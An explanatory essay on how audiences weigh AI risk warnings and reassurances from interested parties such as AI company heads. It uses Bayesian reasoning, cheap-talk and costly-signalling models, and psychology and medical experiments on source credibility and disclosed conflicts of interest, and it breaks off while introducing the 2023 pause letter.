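# How audiences judge the credibility of AI risk statements from interested parties

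## Credibility, interest and costly signals

Few people can check for themselves whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A handful of companies hold the most capable systems, the worst outcomes lie in the future, and specialists disagree about how likely they are. In September 2026, Alex Veiga of the Associated Press wrote that "no one knows" how reasonable the fears are, in ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). So the public and most politicians learn about the danger second-hand, from company heads, scientists, campaigners, investors and former employees. Nearly all of these people gain or lose something depending on whether listeners believe them.

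Economists have studied since the 1970s what a self-interested speaker can convey to a wary listener, and psychologists have tested in the laboratory how people treat advice from someone with a declared stake. Medicine, auditing and the law have rules about conflicts of interest, where a private stake could distort a professional judgement. AI adds a case that the older literature seldom considered, in which manufacturers warn that their own product may endanger everyone.

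On 23 September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies addressed the United Nations. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told the Security Council that "We could lose control of the future to AI". The journalist Mike Pearl, who found the warnings familiar, called the session an "AI spooky story show" in the technology site Gizmodo (Pearl, 2026).

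When the head of an AI company tells governments that its products might cause human extinction, listeners can interpret the warning in two ways. One view is that the warning should harm the business, so the speaker must have a strong reason for giving it, and probably believes it. Sceptics argue that it may help the business, because a machine that could end the world sounds powerful, which appeals to investors. They add that the rules the speaker asks for may hurt smaller rivals more than the speaker's own company, and call this regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Company heads know these objections well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from earlier that month, Amodei (2026) wrote that his company's talk of risk gets it "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

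### Interest, sincerity and truth

An interested party is a speaker who gains or loses, in money, power, career or cause, depending on whether the audience believes the statement. Amodei is one, and so are the investor who says the danger is nonsense and the campaigner whose organisation relies on donations from worried people. Interested parties make both warnings, which are statements that AI poses a serious danger, and reassurances, which are statements that the danger is small, distant or under control.

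Credibility is the degree to which an audience believes a speaker is knowledgeable and truthful. Researchers usually call these two components expertise and trustworthiness, and a speaker can have one without the other. The head of an AI company plainly knows a lot about AI, so doubts about their credibility are mostly about trustworthiness.

A speaker is sincere if they believe what they say, whether or not it is true. Honest people make mistakes, and a liar can say something true by accident. Many arguments about AI warnings overlook this and conclude that a warning must be true because the speaker means it, or false because the speaker profits from it. When Amodei complained in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks, he was accusing the industry of insincerity. Someone could accept that accusation and still think the risks are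 small.

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, separates sincerity from commercial interest more clearly than most. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" and that the proposals in Amodei's essay all benefit Anthropic. He thinks Amodei should not be the one to write the rules, partly because Amodei both believes what he says and profits from it.

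### How far a statement should move a listener

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the speaker's interest a definite place. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% belief is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the statement is if its claim is true than if it is false. For a warning:

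likelihood ratio = P(speaker warns, if the risk is high) ÷ P(speaker warns, if the risk is low)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. A habitual warner would warn 80% of the time if the risk were high and 60% of the time if it were low. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, so a warning from this speaker raises the listener's odds from 0.25 to 0.33 and their belief from 20% to 25%. A selective warner would warn 60% of the time if the risk were high and only 10% of the time if it were low. The ratio is then 6, so a warning raises the odds to 1.5 and the belief to 60%. The selective warner is less likely to warn about a real danger, but their warning is stronger evidence because they rarely warn when the risk is low.

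(All these rates are invented. Nobody has measured how often a given chief executive would warn in a world where AI was harmless.)

The strength of a warning as evidence depends on a ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would give the warning if the risk were high, divided by the probability that they would give it if the risk were low. Money, power and loyalty weaken the evidence by raising the second probability. A speaker who profits from alarm will also warn when the risk is low, which moves the ratio towards 1, where the warning carries no information. The ratio falls below 1 only if the speaker is more likely to warn when the risk is low than when it is high. Learning that a speaker profits from a warning is therefore a reason to give it less weight, but not a reason to think the danger is smaller than one thought before hearing it. Conviction can have the same effect, since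 an honest campaigner who would have reached the same conclusion whatever the evidence also has a ratio of 1.

The same calculation applies to reassurance. If an investor would call the danger overblown 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, hearing that claim lowers a listener's probability that the risk is high from 20% to about 16%.

The rule also explains why two people can hear the same speech and disagree more afterwards. Karpf says that no one can read Amodei's essay neutrally. A reader who thinks him the good AI executive will find responsible leadership in it, and a reader who thinks him a huckster will find "more hucksterdom". Both readers may be reasoning correctly. If both start out 20% confident that the risk is high, and one takes Amodei for a selective warner while the other takes him for a habitual one, they should end at 60% and 25% respectively.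 A third reader who thinks the two possibilities equally likely should average their warning rates (70% if the risk is high, 35% if it is low), which gives a ratio of 2 and raises the same starting belief to 33%. Much of the public disagreement about AI warnings is about which of these rates fits the speaker.

Listeners can overestimate the combined evidence from several speakers if they treat them as independent. Two selective warners who reach their views independently have a combined likelihood ratio of 36, enough to take the listener from 20% to 90%. Two company heads who face the same investors and read the same incident reports are far from independent, so the second speech adds much less than the first.

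### When talk is cheap

The analysis so far takes the speaker's rates as given. Economists ask what determines those rates, and how much information a statement can convey when the listener knows about the speaker's interest and the speaker knows that the listener knows. They call a statement cheap talk when making it carries no direct expense or penalty for the speaker, whether it is true or false.

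*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard answer to how much an interested party's statement can reveal. In its model, a sender knows something that the receiver doesn't, the receiver acts on the sender's message, and the two want somewhat different things. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies, not where it lies within that range.

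Suppose, for example, that the true danger of AI lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand, and that a government chooses how strict to make its rules on the same scale. The government wants the strictness to match the danger, while the speaker, who knows the danger, wants rules 0.1 stricter. The speaker can't credibly report an exact figure. If the government took such reports at face value, a speaker who knew the danger to be 0.5 would report 0.6, the government would learn to subtract, the speaker would learn to add more, and so on.

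The speaker can still communicate credibly in cruder terms. Suppose the speaker can say only "low", meaning the danger is below 0.3, or "high", meaning it is above 0.3. The government responds to "low" with 0.15, the middle of that range, and to "high" with 0.65. A speaker who knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants rules at 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so has no preference between the words. Speakers who know of a smaller danger do better with "low", those who know of a greater one do better with "high", and nobody gains by lying. As the gap between what the two sides want widens, the range covered by "low" shrinks. At a gap of 0.25 it vanishes, and the speaker's words convey nothing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full disclosure is possible when interests coincide, but when they are directly opposed, the listener does no better than if the speaker's words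 were meaningless.

The model's two messages, "low" and "high", cover unequal ranges of danger, and this is its most useful feature for understanding AI warnings. When the speaker wants rules 0.1 stricter than the danger warrants, "low" covers 0 to 0.3 and is fairly precise, while "high" covers 0.3 to 1 and is vague. When the speaker wants rules 0.1 looser than the danger warrants, the boundary moves to 0.7, "high" becomes the more precise message, and a government that hears it sets its rules at 0.85 instead of 0.65. A warning from someone who prefers loose rules is a statement against interest, meaning one that would harm the speaker if the audience believed it. American courts admit some second-hand testimony on much the same reasoning.

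Whether the speeches at the UN deserve the strong reading or the weak one depends on whether the speakers want strict or loose rules, and the evidence on that is mixed. Complying with rules takes money and time, which suggests that companies prefer loose ones. But Karpf complains that Amodei has called only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, namely testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. A company may well want loose rules in general and strict ones where it is ahead. Whether its warning counts as a statement against interest therefore depends on the particular rule it proposes alongside the warning.

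### Signals that cost something

Speakers can also make their statements more credible by doing something costly. Michael Spence worked out the logic for job applicants. Employers can't see ability directly, and any applicant can claim to have it. A diploma might still persuade them, even if the applicant learned nothing useful while earning it, because less able applicants would find it harder to earn.

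*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives an example in which one group of workers produces 1 unit and another produces 2. Each year of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, because they find study easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is 1.5 years, meeting it costs a more productive worker 0.75 and raises their wage by 1, so they study. It would cost a less productive worker 1.5, so they don't. Employers are therefore correct to believe that educated workers are more productive, even though education teaches nobody anything in this example. The requirement has to be between 1 and 2 years, because everyone would meet a lower one and no one would meet a higher one.

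The same idea carries over to warnings. A costly signal is an act that a sincere speaker can afford but an insincere one would not find worth its cost. Write C for the cost of the act and G for what the speaker gains if the audience believes. The act separates the two sorts of speaker when

C(sincere) < G(sincere)  and  C(insincere) > G(insincere)

A company head might back up a warning by holding a finished model off the market for three months, losing $3 billion in sales. A sincere leader, who cares about the danger, might value the government action that could follow at the equivalent of $5 billion. An insincere leader, who wants goodwill and publicity, might value those at $2 billion. Only the sincere leader would then accept the delay, so the audience could tell them apart. If the delay cost $1 billion, both would accept it and the audience would learn nothing. If it cost $6 billion,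 neither would.

In that case the cost is the same for both and the gains differ. Signals can also work when only the costs differ, as with Spence's workers. Suppose two companies each stand to gain $3 billion in trust by letting outside inspectors into their laboratories. Inspection is a $1 billion nuisance for a company with clean practices, but it might cost a company with something to hide $4 billion. Signals of this kind look more promising for AI, since the audience doesn't have to guess the speaker's motives, only to believe that giving up concealment is expensive for a company with something to hide.

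The condition can fail badly if the insincere company has enough to gain from being believed. Suppose it gains $8 billion because the rules that follow will keep small competitors out. It will then pay for any delay that the sincere company would pay for. Patell and Guest (2026) describe this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, their paper on how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to crush them. They point out that an aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from lulling its rivals, so it would match any up-front sacrifice, wait and strike later. They add that sums that look huge today may look trivial to whoever ends up holding such a technology.

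That second point matters for companies. Karpf reports that Anthropic has been boasting of a $30 trillion market while it prepares to sell shares to the public, and he says of Amodei, "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf is in effect asking for a costly signal comparable in size to the potential gain. To judge whether any such act is big enough, an outsider needs some idea of both G and C, and companies publish neither.

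### Four ways to pay

The costs of a signal differ in when the speaker incurs them and in whether the speaker's later conduct can change them. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, combined these two distinctions to identify four kinds of cost, where international relations scholars had previously recognised two. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

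| Kind of cost | When the speaker pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the speaker pays only for breaking the commitment | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | At once | No | Large investment in facilities for testing AI |
| Installment | Over time | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, or tools that account for the chips in data centres |
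| Reducible | At once | Yes: the speaker can win some of it back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Unlike the other signals, tied hands costs the speaker nothing at first, because it is a public pledge. The pledge is credible only because breaking it brings a penalty, so it needs an audience that will notice and can punish the speaker. Sunk costs need no such audience because the money is already spent, but they can show only that the speaker was willing to spend it. Installment costs give the audience something to keep watching, but the speaker may stop paying. Reducible costs change the speaker's own incentives. A company that has already paid for interpretable models recovers part of the money if it later has to explain its system's behavior to a regulator, and loses that benefit if it abandons the models.

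Imbrie, Daniels and Toner gave one case from the industry that concerns sincerity directly. Anthropic held back the first release of Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product, and they counted the lost revenue as an installment cost which made the company's talk of safety more believable. (Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so this praise for a competitor was itself something of a statement against interest.)

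Experiments only partly support the theory that these costs make signals more credible to audiences. In December 2017, Quek ran four experiments in which 1,707 American adults read about a country X that threatens war over a piece of territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly", and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. For tied hands, sunk costs and installments, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0 did, but a cost of 2 did not. For reducible costs, credibility rose at each step. In an earlier game experiment by Quek, determined players were more likely to sink costs, so the signal did carry information, but their opponents were equally likely to back down with or without it.

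If this carries over to AI, small gestures will mostly be wasted. It may not, because Quek told participants exactly what the signal cost, and no one tells a chief executive's listeners that. A warning also describes the world rather than what the speaker will do, as a threat does, so "AI could be a risk to humanity" contains no promise to break. To tie their hands, company heads have to attach a pledge to the warning, such as a promise to stop training if a test comes out badly, and the audience then learns mainly about the pledge.

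Pledges have their own weakness, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Signalling models usually assume that the sender's aims stay fixed, but in practice leaders are replaced, and those who stay change their minds. Patell and Guest were writing about governments, but companies change leaders too, so an honest promise from this year's chief executive is only limited evidence of what the next one will do. Private assurances are the least credible, and Patell and Guest treat them as a textbook case of cheap talk.

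Organisations send some signals unintentionally. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) distinguishes the "natural" signals that organisations give off in the ordinary course of business from "artificial" ones such as agreeing to an audit. Where a company puts its money and staff would be an obvious natural signal to examine, and it is harder to fake than a speech. But these signals are noisy too. An outsider can mistake a delay caused by a chip shortage for a sacrifice, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that commercial actors may think about costs quite differently from governments.

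### Sincere and wrong

Even a perfect costly signal shows only whether the speaker believes the warning, not whether it is true. In 1844, followers of the American preacher William Miller gave away property and left crops standing in the fields because they were sure that Christ would return on 22 October. Their sacrifices were strong evidence that they were sincere, but the prediction was wrong.

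A costly signal shifts a listener's belief more when the speaker is a good judge of the risk. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and a 50% chance that the speaker is insincere and would warn in any case. A sincere speaker warns only when convinced that the risk is high. A poor judge would be convinced 80% of the time if the risk were high and 50% of the time if it were low. A warning alone from this speaker raises the listener's estimate to 23%, and adding an act so costly that no insincere speaker would perform it raises the estimate to 29%. A good judge would also be convinced 80% of the time if the risk were high, but only 10% of the time if it were low. With this speaker, the warning alone raises the estimate to 29%, and adding the costly act raises it to 67%.

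The same sacrifice adds 6 points when the poor judge makes it and 38 when the good one does. Resigning, delaying a product or giving away a fortune doesn't show the audience which of the two is speaking. The audience needs either evidence about the speaker's judgement, such as a record of past forecasts, or evidence about the danger that doesn't come from the speaker.

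## Experiments on speakers with a disclosed interest

Bayes' rule gives the discount that a listener ought to apply to an interested party's statement. Psychologists, and later economists and medical researchers, have measured the discount people actually apply by giving different groups the same message, or nearly the same, and varying who seemed to be behind it. None of the messages concerned AI. In several of these experiments, people did discount what speakers with a stake said, but the size of the discount often seems to have depended more on whether something made them think about the stake than on how far the stake could have distorted the message.

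### The same article under two names

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave history students at Yale a booklet of four short articles and varied the source named for each. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, for example, was attributed either to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated opinion survey, the students had given their opinions on the four topics and rated the sources. 94% rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% rated Pravda trustworthy. They gave their opinions on the topics again straight after reading and four weeks later. Sixty-one students took part all three times, for a total of 244 article readings, half with a trusted source named.

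Immediately after reading, the share of cases that moved towards the article's position, minus the share that moved away, was 23.0% when the article was attributed to a trusted source and 6.6% when it was not. The students learned the facts about equally well either way, scoring 84.0% and 81.5% on a quiz. The gap in persuasion varied a lot by topic. The submarine article moved 36% of readers when attributed to Oppenheimer and none when attributed to Pravda, but the article on the future of cinemas was slightly more persuasive when attributed to a gossip columnist than to Fortune magazine.

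Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14%. Psychologists call the delayed rise in agreement with distrusted sources the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the argument but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source.

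If the sleeper effect occurred with AI warnings, doubts about a company head's motives would fade while the warning itself stuck, but this probably doesn't happen. When Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín pooled the later experiments in a 2004 meta-analysis, they found the effect mainly when people learned the source after the message. Hovland and Weiss had printed the sources' names at the end, whereas news reports about AI usually put the chief executive in the headline. Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect for speakers so closely associated with a position that people think of the speaker whenever they think of the issue, which fairly describes Dario Amodei and AI risk.

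The experiment has two other limits. No group read unsigned articles, so we can't tell whether Oppenheimer's name increased belief or Pravda's reduced it. The researchers also varied the sources' general reputation rather than their interest in the topic; the gossip columnist, for example, had no obvious stake in the number of cinemas.

### Arguing against expectation

In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams separated the effect of a speaker's interest from that of his reputation. Their low-prestige speaker, a convicted criminal, argued either that the courts should have less power or that they should have more. He persuaded few people when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him. When he argued for stronger courts, from which he had nothing to gain, he was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor.

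In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken proposed an explanation of how listeners might judge speakers with a known interest. Participants read about a small western town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal drastically and risk its finances, or gradually and risk permanent damage to the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the drastic clean-up. Some participants learned that he had past ties to industrial interests, and others that he had past ties to environmental ones. Others were told instead who his audience was, either company workers or a crowd of environmentalists and people who lived off tourism.

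The speech persuaded more people when the lawyer's background or audience gave him a reason to take the opposite position. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) explains this result by proposing that listeners ask why a speaker took his position. If his background or audience explains it, they discount what he says, because the facts need not be the reason he said it. Otherwise, they see the facts as the most likely explanation.

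A lawyer with environmental ties might have a knowledge bias, meaning that his past has given him a one-sided picture that he honestly believes. A lawyer addressing environmentalists might have a reporting bias, meaning that he knows better but tells his listeners what they want to hear. Participants judged the lawyer with environmental ties sincere but less convincing, and the lawyer addressing environmentalists insincere. Critics of Amodei are similarly divided between those who think he has spent too long among people who fear AI and those who think his statements are aimed at investors.

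Wood then repeated the test with a new topic and 288 women studying psychology. They read an interview with "Jim H.", a student with strong views for or against free speech, and then a second interview in which he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus. He always argued against the reader's own opinion. A separate group of 79, who never saw the argument, expected his position to follow from his views on free speech. On a 15-point scale of likelihood, they rated the predictable position 12.0 and the surprising one 4.1.

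Jim changed slightly more minds when his position was surprising than when it was predictable. The overall comparison of the surprising, predictable and no-background conditions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p of about 0.08), and neither the surprising nor the predictable condition differed reliably from the one in which readers knew nothing of his views. The effect shrank at each step of the causal chain, from large for readers' explanations of why he held the position, to smaller for how biased they thought he was, to smaller again for their own opinions. Whether he argued moderately or strongly made no difference.

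Wood's readers also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position surprised them. They apparently felt less need to examine his reasons once they had ruled out his background as the cause. People may therefore accept a statement against interest without examining it closely, which is a problem if the speaker is sincere but wrong.

The result may apply only to low-stakes topics, since Wood's readers rated the importance of the pornography issue at 8.9 out of 15. Chaiken (1980) found that people who felt involved in a topic responded to the arguments, while uninvolved people responded to how likeable the speaker was. *The persuasive effects of source credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978) reports two experiments in which a highly credible speaker could be more persuasive than a less credible one, less persuasive, or no different, depending partly on the listener's initial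 opinion.

### Biased but honest

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) defined a source's expertise as the perceived correlation between its reports and what later checks show, and its bias as the expected signed difference between its reports and the truth. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased but has perfect expertise, and its owner can correct each reading by subtracting two kilos. A scale that is right on average but varies by five kilos is much less useful, even though it has no bias. By this account, a stake should make a speaker only slightly less useful if listeners know its direction and size.

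Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty showed in 2020 that ordinary listeners also distinguish bias from dishonesty. People in their experiments could see a speaker as honest but biased by loyalties or experience. Perceived bias reduced the speaker's credibility beyond the effect of any doubts about honesty or expertise. Wood's earlier data were consistent with this, since her readers thought Jim more biased but no less sincere when his position was predictable.

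Company heads tend to answer the charge of bias with evidence of sincerity. A long record of worrying about AI helps against the accusation that the worry is an act, but it may strengthen the accusation that their view is one-sided. Wallace and her colleagues also found that listeners expect a biased speaker to be consistent, and are more surprised when such a speaker changes position than when a dishonest one does. The surprise can make the new position more persuasive if listeners attribute the change to new evidence. A warning from someone who used to dismiss AI risk should therefore persuade listeners more than the same warning from someone who has given it every year.

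### Doctors and drug-company money

The best-studied case of professionals weighing claims from a party with something to sell comes from medicine. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published a randomised study of American internists in the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). They wrote 27 summaries of trials of three invented drugs, varying the trial's rigour (low, medium or high) and the funding disclosure. Each summary named a drug company as funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, or gave no funder.

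The internists were good at spotting weak methods. MDedge reports that they were 36% less likely to say they would prescribe a drug after a low-rigour trial than after a medium-rigour one. But they were also 32% less likely to say so after an industry-funded trial than after one with no stated funder, and they marked down industry-funded trials whether the methods were strong or weak. The researchers objected because they thought that rigour, not funding, should be "a primary determinant" of a trial's credibility, the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports. Jeffrey Drazen agreed with them in an accompanying editorial, *Believe the data*. A commentary in NEJM's digest for clinicians was more forgiving of the doctors and attributed their scepticism to past events.

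It is reasonable to trust speakers with a disclosed interest somewhat less. In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, the odds of a positive result were 3.37 times as high when the lead investigators had financial ties, after adjustment for other characteristics (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 7.9). The link doesn't prove bias, because companies may pick the more promising drugs to test.

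How much readers should discount a company-funded drug trial depends on how rigorous it is. Suppose, using made-up rates, that independent investigators report success for 80% of drugs that work and 10% of drugs that don't, a likelihood ratio of 8. A reader who gave a drug a 50% chance of working should raise that to 89% after a reported success. Company-funded investigators might report success for 90% of drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. The ratio is then 3, and the reader should reach only 75%. A large, blinded trial leaves less room for manipulation, so company funding might raise the false successes only from 10% to 12%. With the 90% rate unchanged, the ratio would be 7.5 and the reader should reach 88%, almost the same as for independent work. Doctors who discount every industry trial equally discount the rigorous ones too much.

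Two later trials, in which the doctors did not know what the researchers were testing, found almost no discount at all.

| Study | Readers and material | Did readers know the study was about funding? | Effect of disclosing industry money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 American internists; summaries of invented trials | Yes | 32% less likely to prescribe than with no stated funder |
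| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 French general practitioners; summaries of 75 real trials | No | Confidence up 0.2 points out of 10 with the funder named, down 0.4 with the authors' conflicts named as well; neither clearly different from zero |
| Tijdink and colleagues | 395 Dutch psychiatrists; summary of an invented trial | No | Credibility down 0.12 points out of 10; not clearly different from zero |

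*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial designed to detect a large effect. Its results are compatible with a fall of up to 1.3 points when summaries gave both funder and conflicts. The Dutch trial, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019), is more informative. The psychiatrists gave an average score of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results. Yet they did not apply this general belief to the summary they read, even though it named the company. They did react to the result itself, and trusted a failed drug trial more than a successful one.

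Kesselheim's internists knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosure, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out while defending their scepticism. This is a good guess at why the results conflict, but the three groups also differed in country and specialty. Results elsewhere are just as mixed. In an experiment mentioned in Robertson's literature review, people were less willing to join a hypothetical clinical trial when the researchers owned a share of an interested business, but payments from the business for each patient recruited made no difference. Listeners seem to have ideas about which kinds of money corrupt, and these ideas may not match how much corruption there is.

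### Declaring an interest

Most professions require people to disclose conflicts of interest, on the theory that listeners can then adjust for them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this theory in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with a task that involved estimating the value of coins in jars. They split 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University into advisers and estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's written suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. They earned more the closer their estimates were to the true value.

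In one condition advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two they earned more when the estimator guessed high. Estimators in one of these two conditions read a note in large bold type, directly under the suggestion, that told them so. The averages, as Cain gives them in his dissertation, were:

| | Shared interest | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
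| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict of interest gave estimates $3.32 above their private ones, and those with a disclosed conflict went $7.10 above. Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers who expect listeners to subtract from their estimates may add more to compensate, and advisers may feel that exaggerating is more acceptable once listeners have been warned, which Cain and his colleagues call moral licensing. Both would lead to the cycle of adding and subtracting in Crawford and Sobel's theory, but in the theory the listener subtracts the right amount.

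The students subtracted too little. On average, they took $3.35 off the suggestions when the conflict was undisclosed and $6.02 off when they knew about it. The suggestions were $4.00 higher with disclosure, so the additional $2.67 corrected for about two-thirds of the extra exaggeration. The increase in discounting was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and the fall in the students' earnings was borderline (p = 0.052).

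Estimators had difficulty correcting for the bias partly because advisers exaggerated by different amounts. The standard deviation of their exaggeration rose from $4.10 to $6.35 with disclosure. The note was the same for every adviser, so in Birnbaum and Stegner's terms, estimators could learn the sign of the bias from it but not the size. The size varied too much between advisers for any single correction to work.

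Students tended to undervalue the coins in the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value than honest advice. The researchers therefore also measured errors against what well-informed, unconflicted advisers privately thought. Measured against the real values, an undisclosed conflict did not increase average errors ($5.14, against $5.25 with a shared interest), but a disclosed conflict did ($6.69). Cain ran a further study on house prices to avoid this problem, and disclosure affected earnings in a similar way.

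People find it hard to discount a suggestion even when they know that someone is trying to mislead them. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the American population, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low, and others that it was random. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, but the disclosures had no significant effect.

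Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the jar experiment online with photographs of jars. Estimators missed the informed value by $3.56 on average with unbiased advice, by $4.85 with biased advice and no disclosure, and by $6.49 with biased advice and a disclosure. This replicates only the listeners' half of the original result, because Robertson wrote the advice himself from the average suggestions in the 2005 study, which already included the advisers' extra exaggeration. He also found that disclosure could help when the adviser knew little more than the listener, and tended to hurt when the adviser knew much more. Disclosure also helped when an unbiased adviser was available. Access to an unbiased adviser improved accuracy more than anything else he tried, though people were poor judges of when they needed one.

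Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosure can backfire, but Decision Science News quotes them as saying, "We do not believe that this is a general result". Their advisers were anonymous, and each estimator got a randomly chosen one in every round, so no adviser could build or lose a reputation. A company head who declares a stake in AI and then exaggerates has to face the same audience again, and can lose credibility with it.

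### Predictions for warnings about AI

If Eagly, Wood and Chaiken are right, the effect of a company head's warning depends on what the listener thinks company heads want. Someone who assumes that Sam Altman wants calm customers and light regulation should find his warning to the Security Council persuasive, much as Walster's participants were persuaded by the criminal who asked for stronger courts. Someone who assumes that fear attracts investors, or that rules would keep out rivals, can explain the warning without supposing there is any danger, and should learn little from it. Reassurance should be more persuasive to the second listener, who doesn't expect it, than to the first, who does.

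An average can hide differences in how people interpret a warning. Suppose half of an audience thinks a warning goes against the speaker's interest and becomes 10 points more concerned, while the other half takes it as marketing and doesn't move. The average would rise by 5 points, which would wrongly suggest that everyone is mildly persuadable. Researchers could detect the split by asking each participant, before the warning, what they expect the speaker to say. Wood asked this only of a separate group who never saw Jim's argument, so her data can't show whether the most surprised readers were also the most persuaded. People who take a warning as marketing should mostly ignore it rather than become less concerned, since Wood's predictable speakers were about as persuasive as those with no known background.

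The effect on belief should also be smaller than the effect on the speaker's image, since Wood's readers changed their minds about Jim's motives much more than about pornography. A chief executive who seems to speak against interest may look honest to people without making them more worried about AI. If awareness does explain the difference between Kesselheim's doctors and the French and Dutch ones, a critic who spells out the company's stake beside the warning should weaken the warning considerably, while a line noting only that the speaker runs an AI company may have no effect.

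How well these findings transfer to AI is uncertain, mainly because the experimenters chose interests that were obvious to everyone. A drug company wants doctors to prescribe its drugs, a criminal wants lenient courts, and the advisers' pay was printed under their advice. With AI, people disagree about what the speaker's interest would lead the speaker to say. The experimenters didn't ask participants to work that out, so the results don't show how people decide, or how far they choose the account of the speaker's motives that suits their existing view of AI.

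The speakers were also fictional or unknown to the participants, who judged them from a few lines of background, whereas many people who hear Altman already have an opinion of him. Most participants were students who read one message about a subject that barely affected them. Listeners who are more affected by a subject may examine the arguments more closely.

Someone can eventually check the true value of a drug or a jar of coins. Even so, the estimators who learned the true value after each of the last three rounds did no better than before, and earned slightly less. A listener judging a warning about extinction gets no such feedback.

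None of these experiments included a manufacturer calling its own product dangerous. A 2005 study by Mercer, which Cain cites, may be the closest parallel in this literature. It found that managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings gained credibility, at least for a while. But investors can see within a few months whether a profit warning was right, and they have little reason to suspect that a company gains from issuing one.

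## The letters calling for a pause (2023) and a ban on superintelligence (2025)

Participants in those experiments judged one speaker at a time, but the Future of Life Institute has published two statements on AI with thousands of signatories each. The institute is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, gathered more than 30,000 signatures. A shorter statement in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, and gathered more than 130,000.

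### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every major developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies couldn't arrange one quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, while other AI research could continue.

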